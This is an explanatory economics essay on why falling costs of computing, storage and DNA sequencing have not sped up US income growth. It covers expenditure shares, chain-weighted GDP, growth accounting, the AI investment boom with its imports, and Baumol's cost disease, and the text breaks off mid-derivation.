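# Why exponential technology trends have not raised economic growth

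## Exponential technology costs, steady income growth and why the pair is puzzling

In the United States, output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, a period that includes the arrival of electric light, the car, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. Over the past several decades, the cost of a computation, of a gigabyte of storage and of reading a human genome has fallen by roughly 30 to 45 percent a year, and computers have spread into almost every trade. Around 2000, some technologists concluded that income growth was about to speed up, but it did not. Economists explain the gap in several ways: cheap technologies make up a small part of total spending, computers leave many necessary tasks undone, technical progress requires more and more research, inventions take decades to raise productivity, and official statistics may miss some of the gains.

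### Three falling costs

A laptop may cost $1,000 one year and a newer one $1,000 five years later. If the newer laptop does eight times as many computations per second, the price of a computation has fallen by seven-eighths. Economists call the price of a fixed amount of performance a quality-adjusted price, and this is the kind of price that has fallen so fast.

The longest record of computing costs comes from the economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* He tracked the cost of a standard computation in constant prices and reported that it fell by an average of 53 percent a year from 1940 to 2014. That rate would reduce the cost by a factor of about 10²⁴ over 74 years, but the vertical axis of his graph covers only 16 powers of ten. The rate fits the graph if it describes growth in computations per dollar. In that case, a dollar bought nearly 50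 trillion times more computing in 2014 than in 1940, and the cost of a computation fell by about 35 percent a year.

Nordhaus thought that improvement in individual chips might have slowed in the decade before he wrote, but that parallel processing, cloud computing and better software had made up the loss for many applications. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) makes a rougher comparison that extends to the present, noting that desktop computers now have 100 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s. Over fifty years, that is a doubling roughly every two years, though an average over such a long period would hide any recent slowdown.

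In 1980 the company now called Seagate sold a 5-megabyte hard drive for about $1,500, or $300,000 per gigabyte. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* gives the price of a 30-terabyte business solid-state drive as $22,600, or 75 cents per gigabyte. The ratio in its title implies that hard drives cost about 4 cents per gigabyte. Even without adjusting for inflation, the price of disk storage has fallen by a factor of about seven million.

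These prices have recently risen. Solid-state and hard drives have both doubled in price because AI data centres need so much storage, as Shanklin reported in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (2026). Memory chips, which hold the data a computer is working on, rose far more. According to Counterpoint Research analysts cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the price of DRAM, the standard type, rose from 20–30 cents per gigabit to about $2 ($16 per gigabyte). If a technology's cost halves every two years, a rise of that size cancels about six years of progress.

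Demand explains most of the rise in memory prices. TechRadar reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year before, while the quantity shipped grew by only about 4 percent, and that the three big manufacturers made record profits. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), from the market researcher TrendForce, forecasts that the large cloud companies will nearly double their capital spending in 2026 as they build for AI. Buyers are bidding for a supply that takes years to expand, and nothing in these figures suggests that the chips became harder to make.

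The price of flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, may already have peaked. Han (2026), in *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, reports that after about 18 months of increases, suppliers can no longer raise prices. Kwon (2026), in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, relays a later TrendForce forecast that flash contract prices will fall during 2027 while DRAM stays scarce. The exponential decline is a tendency over decades, and prices can rise for years during that time.

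DNA sequencing has the steepest cost curve. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* (Wetterstrand and LoTempio, 2026) gives the full series of costs reported by laboratories that the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) funded. Sequencing a human genome cost $95.3 million in September 2001 and $562 in May 2022. The cost fell by an average of 44 percent a year, but the rate was rarely close to that average. Until October 2007 the cost fell by about 35 percent a year. The laboratories then changed to a new generation of machines, and by January 2012 the cost had fallen more than 900-fold from its 2007 level. Over the next ten years, the decline slowed to about 22 percent a year.

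These are estimates for a standard product. The institute multiplies the cost of raw sequence by the size of a human genome and by the number of times a machine must read each stretch to get a reliable result. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the total includes labour, chemicals, overheads and machines written off over three years. It leaves out most of the analysis that makes the sequence useful to a doctor or a biologist. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that any single curve will replace this one, because laboratories now combine machines with different strengths.

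For the years since, this section relies on company announcements. In August 2026, Human Longevity (2026) began offering the public a clinical-grade genome for $599. In October, the manufacturer Ultima Genomics (2026) launched products that it says make a $60 genome possible. Neither figure directly extends the NHGRI series, because the $599 is a retail price and the $60 is a manufacturer's figure for what its machines can do.

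### Two percent a year

Suppose an economy makes only bread, selling 100 loaves at $2 one year and 103 loaves at $2.20 the next. Spending rises by 13 percent, but real GDP rises by 3 percent because it is calculated using the same prices for both years. If the population grows by 1 percent, real GDP per person rises by about 2 percent. Economists often call real GDP per person "income per person" because whatever an economy produces is somebody's income.

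That last number is close to the American record. Jones writes that US growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In lecture slides for the same essay, Jones plots income per person against a line of exactly 2.0 percent growth. The line fits the data well from 1870 onward except for the Great Depression and the recovery during and after the Second World War, which the economics blog Conversable Economist identifies as the visible departures.

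Steady income growth of 2 percent a year is itself exponential. Income after t years is the starting income times 1.02 to the power t, so it doubles in about 35 years and multiplies by nearly 20 in 150. Computing costs and income therefore both change exponentially, but at different rates.

 In the 35 years that income takes to double, a technology that halves in cost every two years becomes about 185,000 times cheaper.

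| Series | Period | Average change per year | Time to halve or double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a computation (Nordhaus, read as above) | 1940–2014 | −35% | halves in 1.6 years |
| Hard-drive storage, per gigabyte | 1980–2026 | −29% | halves in 2 years |
| Sequencing a human genome (Wetterstrand and LoTempio) | 2001–2022 | −44% | halves in 1.2 years |
| US income per person (Jones) | since 1870 | +2% | doubles in 35 years |

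How constant growth has been depends on what one measures. Output can rise because people work more or have more equipment, or because they get more out of the same inputs. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP, also called multifactor productivity) is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not account for. Suppose a bakery's working hours rise by 1 percent, its ovens and other capital by 4 percent, and its output by 3 percent. If a third of its income goes to the owners of capital and the rest to workers, the extra inputs account for two-thirds of 1 percent plus one-third of 4 percent, or 2 percent. The remaining 1 percent is TFP growth.

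American TFP growth has been much less steady than income growth. It peaked around the middle of the twentieth century and has mostly been lower since. Other rich countries fit a 2 percent line less neatly than the United States does. Western Europe and Japan grew much faster than the United States for some decades after 1945, while they were catching up, and then slowed.

The economist Thomas Philippon doubts that productivity grows exponentially and argues that it grows by constant amounts. An index that starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year grows by 2 percent at first, but by only 1 percent once it reaches 200. Over twenty years this is hard to tell apart from steady 2 percent growth, since the index reaches 140 rather than 149. Over a century it reaches 300, while steady 2 percent growth would take it to 724.

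Jones elsewhere calls the fit of US income to a straight line "remarkable", but warns that growth theory gives reasons to expect both slower and faster growth in future. If TFP growth peaked in mid-century, or if productivity rises by constant amounts, it is more striking that growth did not accelerate in the computer age.

Jones suggests that electrification, engines, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If so, 2 percent is the growth rate that a steady supply of great inventions sustains. Income data alone cannot distinguish this possibility from one in which computers mattered little, because nobody can observe how fast America would have grown without them.

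### Why growth should have accelerated

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the best-known case for acceleration, and he developed it in a 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. The argument comes down to four premises:

1. The cost of computing, storage, sequencing and similar technologies keeps falling exponentially.
2. Technical improvement drives productivity, and productivity drives income.
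3. Improvement in one technology carries over to the whole economy.
4. Better machines speed up further improvement.

If all four premises hold, the growth rate of income should rise. Without the feedback in premise 4, the other three would imply fast growth at a constant rate.

To support premise 1, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. His argument did not depend on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he expected to end by 2019. Any one method improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, and he argued that a new method takes over as the old one flattens. Integrated circuits were already the fifth method, after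 mechanical, relay, vacuum-tube and transistor machines. The genome series shows one such change of method in 2008, when costs fell dramatically, followed by a decade of slower decline.

Economists broadly accept premise 2, with a reservation about what counts as technical. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the claim undeniable if improvement includes changes in organisations and institutions. The essay adds that tracing a productivity gain to a particular invention is notoriously hard.

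Kurzweil wrote premise 4 down as a small model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, with c₁ and c₂ as constants. Computing power depends on knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so that knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially at the constant rate c₁c₂. He then let spending on computers grow exponentially too, at a rate n. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times power, and its growth rate becomes c₁c₂e^(nt), which rises for ever. This is what he means by double exponential growth. (The solution he printed is a slightly different function, whose exponent rises with the square of time, but its growth rate also keeps increasing.)

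The model has no variable for economic output. In it, computers lead to better computers, but the claim that this makes incomes grow faster rests entirely on premise 3. The model also leaves out engineers, although chip progress has required a growing research effort.

How much improvement in one technology affects the rest of the economy depends partly on its expenditure share, the fraction of total spending, at current prices, that goes to it. A household that spends $3,000 of its $100,000 budget on electronics gives them a share of 3 percent. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist. Shares can be far larger for particular buyers. TrendForce estimates that memory chips will account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026.

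The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly buyers shift toward a good when its relative price falls. With a constant σ, multiplying the relative price of computing by p multiplies the relative quantity people buy by p^(−σ) and relative spending by p^(1−σ). If the relative price halves and σ is 2, the relative quantity quadruples and relative spending doubles. If σ is 0.5, the relative quantity rises by a factor of about 1.4 and relative spending falls by about 30 percent. If σ is 1, relative spending doesn't change. A technology whose relative price falls for decades will therefore come to account for most of the budget when σ is above 1 and a tiny share when σ is below 1, even if people use much more of it.

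A weak form of premise 3, that cheaper computing helps most industries to some extent, is easy to accept but does not imply acceleration. The argument requires gains across the economy roughly as large as those in the technology itself, and Kurzweil supported this mainly with examples. A bank paid one cent to process a transaction over the internet, compared with more than a dollar with a teller ten years earlier. BP Amoco's cost of finding oil had fallen from nearly $10 a barrel to less than $1. These savings are large, but each applies to only one part of the business. A bank has other costs besides tellers, and an oil company must still drill, pump and ship what it finds.

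### The forecast and the record

The productivity figures of the late 1990s seemed to support Kurzweil's view. He noted that output per worker had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 percent a year after that, and at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in one quarter of 2000. As he understood it, the Federal Reserve believed that the whole economy could grow by at most 3.5 percent a year without causing inflation, and he argued that it could safely grow faster. He expected recessions to be shallow and short, and the underlying growth rate to keep doubling about every decade.

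Kurzweil's 2005 book describes the law of accelerating returns as "fundamentally an economic theory". In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Arnold Kling (2005) quotes this line and works out what the theory would imply. If the rate of innovation doubles every decade, he reasons, the rate of productivity growth should too, rising from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. Average income would rise about sevenfold, from $35,000 to more than $250,000 in the same purchasing power. The book does not give this projection, but it follows directly from the doubling that Kurzweil announced in 2001.

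Income that grows 2 percent a year rises by about half in twenty years. By FAI's count, US real GDP grew by more than 3.5 percent in only two years between 2002 and 2024. These were 2004, when the housing boom was beginning, and 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic recession. That period also included the deepest recession since the 1930s, which began in late 2007. These figures are for total GDP, which also rises with population, so growth per person was lower still.

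An economy on its old trend occasionally has a few strong quarters, so the recent ones support Kurzweil less than they first appear to. Most of the quarterly growth rates available for 2025 were above 3.5 percent, but quarterly rates vary widely. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to the quarters since late 2020 and found that 5 percent growth in a future quarter would fall within the model's 99 percent prediction range, while 10 percent would fall outside it.

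The reasoning behind a prediction may still be right even if the predicted date was wrong. Jones, who documents the steady 2 percent income growth, thinks it quite possible that machines able to do all human work would raise the growth rate, though slowly. But the growth record is strong evidence against the claim that falling computing costs had already begun to raise the rate by 2001.

Kurzweil has since conceded much of this. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which FAI quotes at length, he wrote that "productivity growth as traditionally measured has actually slowed" since the 1990s, and called the slowdown a great economic mystery. His preferred explanation is that GDP omits most of the value of digital products. This lets him keep his claims about falling costs and feedback between machines, but it changes premise 3. The gains now reach people as free or nearly free services, and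 measured output need not grow faster.

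## How much a fast-improving product adds to measured growth

To calculate GDP, statisticians add up products as different as computers and haircuts by weighting each one by its price. A product's effect on growth therefore depends on how fast its output grows and on its share of total spending. If people spend little on a technology, it can improve faster than anything else in the economy and still add only a few tenths of a percentage point to growth.

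### Growth as a weighted sum

Let pᵢ be the price of product i and qᵢ the quantity that the economy makes in a year. Total output at those prices is

Y = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

If prices stay fixed and the quantity of product i grows at the rate gᵢ, that product adds pᵢqᵢgᵢ to output. Dividing by Y gives the growth rate of the whole economy:

g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ, where sᵢ = pᵢqᵢ / Y

Each sᵢ is an expenditure share, so aggregate growth is the sum of every product's growth multiplied by its share of spending.

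A product that accounts for 2 percent of spending and whose quality-adjusted output grows by 30 percent a year adds 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 percentage points, to annual growth. To add 2 points, the usual annual growth of the American economy, it would need a share of 2/30, or nearly 7 percent.

Under this formula, steady exponential progress in one product does not make economic growth speed up. If the product's share stays at 2 percent and its improvement stays at 30 percent a year, it contributes 0.6 percentage points every year, and that contribution is already part of the 2 percent growth trend. Growth speeds up only if the share or the rate of improvement keeps rising.

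The economist Charles Hulten proved a similar rule for total factor productivity (TFP) in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978). Hulten's theorem states that in an economy with competitive, undistorted markets, a small productivity gain in one industry raises the whole economy's TFP by that gain times the industry's sales divided by GDP. In symbols,

aggregate TFP growth = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + Dₙaₙ, where Dᵢ = sales of industry i / GDP

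and aᵢ is TFP growth in industry i. Sales here include sales to other firms, so the weights add up to more than one. Suppose a chip maker sells $1 billion of chips to a computer maker, which sells $2 billion of computers to households. GDP is $2 billion, and the chip maker's weight is 0.5. If it learns to make the same chips with 10 percent fewer resources, it frees resources worth $100 million, which is 5 percent of GDP.

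Nothing else about the industry enters the formula. A chip that every factory depends on has the same weight as a perfume with the same sales. This holds only for small changes. When a price halves repeatedly, the shares change, so the calculation must be redone each year with the new shares.

### Which year's prices

The statistician's choice of prices makes little difference to measured growth over one year, but it can make an enormous difference over twenty years if one product's price has collapsed.

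A hypothetical economy starts out spending $98 on services and $2 on computing. Each year, the output of services grows 1 percent at a constant price, while the quantity of computing grows 40 percent and its price falls 30 percent. After 20 years, the economy produces 1.22 times as many services and 837 times as much computing.

At first-year prices, services in the final year are worth $120 and computing $1,673, so output has risen about 18-fold. By the final year, a unit of computing costs less than a thousandth of what it did in the first. If the same quantities are valued at final-year prices, output rises from $98.00 to $120.91, or by a factor of 1.23.

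| Prices used | Output after 20 years (start = 1) | Average growth per year | Growth in first year | Growth in last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year's | 17.9 | 15.5% | 1.8% | 36% |
| Chain-weighted | 1.35 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Last year's | 1.23 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

Growth in the first row climbs from under 2 percent to 36 percent, which looks like the acceleration that Kurzweil predicted. It climbs because computing, valued at the old prices, comes to make up more than nine-tenths of output. But the share of their money that people spend on computing falls from 2 percent to about 1 percent, because the quantity they buy rises slightly more slowly than the price falls.

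The middle row uses the method that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that calculates American GDP, adopted in 1996. Chain weighting compares only neighbouring periods. For each pair of years the agency works out growth twice, at the earlier year's prices and at the later year's, and takes the geometric mean:

growth factor = √[ (Σ pₜ₋₁qₜ / Σ pₜ₋₁qₜ₋₁) × (Σ pₜqₜ / Σ pₜqₜ₋₁) ]

It then multiplies the annual growth factors together. In the example, output grows in the first year by 1.8 percent at the old prices and 1.5 percent at the new ones, for a combined rate of 1.7 percent. In each later year, computing's weight reflects its share of buyers' spending at the time.

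Before 1996 the agency valued output in all years at the prices of a single base year, which it moved forward from time to time. Each move changed the measured growth rates of past years, and falling computer prices made these revisions too large to ignore. The economist Karl Whelan calculated in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000) that American output grew by 4.5 percent in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8 percent at 1980 prices, and 37.4 percent at 1970 prices.

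John Wentworth's widely read essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) concludes from this arithmetic that a smooth GDP curve reveals almost nothing about upheavals in electronics. Wentworth notes that US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although the laptop, phone and internet connection on an ordinary desk would each have cost more than a hundred times an average annual income then, if anyone could have made them at all. He argues that a product whose price collapses drops out of the calculation when past growth is measured using recent prices, so real GDP growth mostly tracks goods that technology has not transformed, such as housing.

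This claim is right about fixed recent prices but too strong for the chained figures that the United States publishes. In Wentworth's own example, an economy spends equally on apples and brass. The price of brass then falls by 90 percent and people use five times as much of it, while the price and quantity of apples stay the same. Output triples at the old prices and rises by 36 percent at the new ones. The chained figure, which Wentworth does not calculate, doubles. Brass counts heavily in the year its price falls and less afterwards. Wentworth acknowledges that the United States uses chaining and that a boom in one sector can raise chained growth for a few years before falling prices reduce that sector's weight.

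First-year prices, which make the computer age look spectacular, are also a poor guide to what computing is worth. At 1960 prices, the transistors in a single modern chip would be worth billions of dollars. People paid those prices for the few transistors of 1960 because they had uses that justified the cost, but they would not have paid as much for the billionth transistor. In an update to his essay, Wentworth concedes that GDP at 1960 prices would not measure well-being either.

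The steady 2 percent growth trend means only that the weighted sum has been steady, and very different histories of individual technologies can produce the same sum. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) goes further, with a model in which measured GDP keeps growing although the quantity, quality and variety of goods need not grow exponentially. In the model, a constant number of new goods appears each period, and growth comes from how their prices and quantities change afterward.

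Wentworth also infers that GDP would stay smooth through a sudden jump in artificial intelligence, because goods that AI did not affect would dominate the total. He is right if people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever AI makes cheap. If that share grows instead, the weight of those products in GDP rises along with their output, and GDP growth speeds up.

### How large the shares are

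Businesses mostly use computers to make other things, so the importance of computers can be measured by what companies implicitly pay to use them. If a bank produces $100 million of value added in a year and renting its computers for that year would cost $4 million, computers account for 4 percent of its income.

In the United States, computers earned about 3.7 percent of income in the private business sector before the dot-com boom and 4.3 percent at its height, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026) in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Their share has since dropped to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Falling prices have outweighed rising quantities, as happens when the elasticity of substitution is below one. At this lower share, the stock of computers has to grow about 43 percent faster than it did in 2000 to contribute as much to growth.

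Jones and Tonetti estimate that total factor productivity in the industry that makes computers and electronics grew 12.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2017, compared with 1.2 percent for private business as a whole since 1950. An industry with productivity growth that fast adds about 0.13 percentage points to aggregate growth for every 1 percent of GDP it accounts for. It would have to make up about 16 percent of the economy to add 2 points.

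Estimates of software's share of GDP depend on how software is defined. Jones uses 2 percent. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, also count systems for delivering software and arrive at about 4 percent in some economies. They point out that steam engine production reached 4 percent of GDP only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared. Software starts from a much larger base than steam did, so the same rate of improvement would add more to measured growth.

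The other technologies whose costs have fallen exponentially are smaller still. The Semiconductor Industry Association put worldwide chip sales at about $630 billion in 2024, roughly 0.6 percent of world GDP. Seagate and Western Digital, which make most of the world's hard drives, had combined revenue of less than $20 billion in their 2025 financial years, or under 0.02 percent. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, had revenue of just over $4 billion in 2024.

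Genome sequencing adds little to measured growth because spending on it is so small. When the cost of a genome falls by 44 percent a year, a constant budget buys 79 percent more sequencing each year. Illumina's 2024 revenue equaled 0.015 percent of US GDP. Even if Americans had bought everything it sold, growth of 79 percent would have added only about a hundredth of a percentage point to US GDP growth. Medicines and diagnoses that exist only because sequencing is cheap would count separately, in the industries that sell them.

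Chips have become a larger share of world spending since 2024, largely because memory prices rose. Real GDP growth includes only the small increase in memory shipments, so a boom driven by prices enriches manufacturers but adds little to measured output.

### Growth accounting and the boom of 1995 to 2004

Economists use a method called growth accounting to divide up the growth of output per hour worked, much as the bakery example divided up the growth of output. The method weights the growth of each type of capital by the share of income it earns and adds the effect of a more skilled workforce.

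Information technology adds to measured growth in two ways. Firms that use computers and software give each worker more capital, which economists call the use effect. Firms that make computers and software also become more productive. The production effect is their TFP growth multiplied by their share of output.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, applied the method to computers in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994). They found that computers contributed little to growth and did not find this very puzzling, because computers were still only a tiny part of the capital that businesses owned. But in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they found that productivity growth had risen by about 1 percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and that using information technology and making computers accounted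 for about two-thirds of the increase.

They later extended the record with David Byrne, another Federal Reserve economist, in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013). The table shows their results alongside recent ones from Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues' *Supplemental Appendix to AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2026). The later rows cover only software and research on software, so they leave out hardware's contribution.

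| Period and source | Growth of output per hour (% a year) | Use effect (points) | Production effect (points) | Total from technology (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel) | 1.56 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 1995–2004 (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel) | 3.06 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 1.50 |
| 2004–2012 (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel) | 1.56 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 2012–2017 (Bontadini and colleagues, software only) | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
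| 2017–2024 (Bontadini and colleagues, software only) | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 1.02 |

Information technology did raise growth from 1995 to 2004. Output per hour grew about twice as fast as in the previous two decades, and information technology supplied about half of both the growth and the increase. During those years, companies were buying computers rapidly and the income share of computers was near its peak. Afterwards, the contribution of information technology fell below its pre-1995 level, and productivity growth returned to exactly its earlier rate.

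Dale Jorgenson, Mun Ho and Kevin Stiroh found much the same pattern with somewhat different data in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008). They attributed 43 percent of productivity growth to information technology between 1973 and 1995, 59 percent in the second half of the 1990s and 38 percent from 2000 to 2006.

These figures depend on the assumption that each type of capital earns what it contributes. They also do not show how fast the economy would have grown without computers, because companies would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have raised output. But the use effect leaves out any gain beyond the normal return on the investment. If a retailer reorganises its warehouses around a new computer system and becomes much more efficient, the extra gain appears as TFP growth in retailing.

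The most recent period resembles a smaller version of the 1990s boom. Software-producing industries grew from 5.2 to 6.3 percent of business output between the two periods, and their TFP growth rose from 2.5 to 5.6 percent a year. The production effect, which is share multiplied by growth, therefore rose from 0.13 to 0.35 percentage points. Software's share of income also rose, from 4.9 to 6.9 percent. This is consistent with the falling share for computers, because nearly half of the software figure is research and development, which the study estimated separately. The share for software products alone rose only from 3.0 to 3.5 percent.

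In the published paper, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) interpret these results as evidence that AI is already visible in official productivity statistics. The link to software is much better supported than the link to AI. Official statistics do not list AI separately, and Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond (2026), in *AI and the rise of software investment*, explain that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics includes it only as part of the software that businesses use. According to Bontadini and colleagues' appendix, companies were still spending eight times as much of their own money on software research as on AI research in 2022, so most of what the study measures must be other kinds of software.

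Newer figures are inconclusive. Axios' *Productivity is booming* (2026) reports an analysis by the economist Ernie Tedeschi showing that output per hour rose by 2.5 percent over a recent year, compared with an average of 1.6 percent over two decades. But TFP barely changed. Tedeschi found that the gain came from heavier use of existing capital, and that industries that now use a lot of AI already had faster productivity growth before the pandemic. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that hours worked have been falling, while the 1990s boom began with a rise in output.

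### The AI investment surge

AI has recently affected growth much more through building data centres than through any measured gain in efficiency. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. As a share of US GDP, it rose from 0.6 percent in 2022 to 1.2 percent in 2025, and is forecast to reach 2.4 percent in 2026. By comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

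The share rule gives a rough upper limit on what this spending can add to growth. Spending that starts at 1.2 percent of GDP and nearly doubles in a year adds about 1.2 points if all of it goes to American production at constant prices. These conditions don't fully hold. The five companies build all over the world, and some of what they build has little to do with AI. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's physical assets at the end of 2025 (Soto, Thieu and Allen 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). Prices of computers and related equipment, which had been falling, also rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*).

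Imports make the largest difference. GDP is consumption plus investment, government purchases and exports, minus imports. When an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 million, so GDP stays the same. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure includes.

Imported AI equipment is added to GDP as investment and subtracted as imports, so the two entries cancel out. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) concludes that AI investment is holding American growth back. It cites analysts who calculate that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, but their calculation leaves out the matching investment.

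Much of the equipment comes from abroad. A study by the Federal Reserve economist Michael Waugh, which Fortune (2026) described in April, found that imports of AI-related products had grown by 73 percent since 2023, while other imports had grown by 3 percent. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth that ignore imports can be far too high. Gizmodo collects estimates for 2025 that differ widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of the year, while Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment for the whole year at "basically zero". Pantheon Macroeconomics produced an estimate between the two, which Fortune (2026) reported in February. It found that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the average growth of 2.5 percent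 over the first three quarters.

The Federal Reserve economists Soto and colleagues published an explicit method for estimating AI's contribution to growth. They add the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. Because some imported computers go to households, they reduce the import figure by the share of consumer goods in the relevant trade. They warn that each of these categories also includes spending unrelated to AI.

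Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI contributed 0.73 points of the 2.1 percent total growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. Before that subtraction, the contribution was nearly 1.2 points. The Dutch bank ING found a similar proportion for the year to the second quarter. On its broadest measure, technology investment made up 50 percent of growth. Computers and software alone made up 44 percent, or 36 percent after subtracting net imports.

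A third of growth is a large contribution from such a small part of the economy, but total growth in that first quarter was close to its usual rate. Some of the investment may have displaced other activity. Baker argues that data centres are drawing construction workers and materials away from other projects, and notes that building outside the sector has been falling since the start of 2025. If so, other activity would have supplied part of the 0.73 points without the investment.

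GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). In the agency's first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so growth of 9.6 percent adds about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth.

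Yet the net contribution of AI in that quarter may have been close to zero. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. This comparison probably understates the effect of AI, because it leaves out investment in data centre buildings and power stations. Companies also had a reason to import early, because a new US tariff on some semiconductor materials and products was due in December, Kommersant reports. Imported equipment still in a warehouse counts as an import and an addition to inventories, but not yet as investment in computers.

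Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If the five companies spent 2.4 percent of GDP in both 2026 and 2027, their spending would grow only as fast as the economy and would add about 0.05 percentage points to growth in 2027. Wachter and Wachter expect that spending to reach $1.09 trillion in 2027, or 3.4 percent of GDP, which would add roughly another point before subtracting imports. To keep adding a point a year for the decade after 2026, the companies would have to raise their spending to about an eighth of American GDP.

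## Baumol's cost disease and the growing share of slow sectors

If falling prices shrink a technology's share of spending, products that have hardly improved make up more of the economy. The economist William Baumol worked out the consequences in the 1960s, after studying why orchestras and theatres were always short of money.

### The string quartet

When Baumol and Bowen wrote *Performing Arts* (1966), American output per hour had been rising by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, but few inventions could save labour in live performance. Their best-known example, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Performing it takes four players a combined three hours of work, as it did in Schubert's lifetime. Musicians' pay still has to rise, or people who could earn far more elsewhere would stop becoming musicians.

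Inside the Arts' *Baumol Effect Is A Blessing, Not A Disease* repeats the economist Alex Tabarrok's numerical example of the effect. Adjusted for inflation, the average American wage rose from $1.14 an hour in 1826 to $26.44 in recent times. A performance of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 takes 2.66 hours of labour, so its labour cost rose from about $3 to about $70. An average worker still has to work 2.66 hours to pay for it. The quartet has become more expensive only relative to goods such as clothing and lighting, which now take much less work to make.

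Even musicians have gained something from technology, because they can travel faster, but the playing itself takes as long as ever. Mozart's journey from Vienna to a performance in Frankfurt in 1790 took six days, and *Baumol's common cold*, from the Eastman School of Music, puts the same trip today at six hours.

### Two sectors and one wage

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) turned the example into a model of the whole economy, with a progressive sector, where output per hour keeps rising, and a stagnant sector, where it rises only occasionally. Baumol thought the nature of the work determines which sector an activity belongs to. The buyer of an air conditioner does not care how many hours of work went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing them. In teaching, the work is itself the product, so parents regard a class of 50 as worse teaching rather than a gain in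 productivity.

To keep the mathematics simple, Baumol ignored all costs except wages and held productivity in the stagnant sector constant. If L is the number of workers, Y is output and r is the growth rate of productivity in the progressive sector, then

stagnant output: Y_S = aL_S

progressive output: Y_P = bL_P e^(rt)

where a and b are constants. Workers can move between the sectors, so both pay the same wage. Baumol let the wage grow as fast as progressive productivity, w = w₀e^(rt). Dividing the wage by output per worker gives the cost of one unit of each product:

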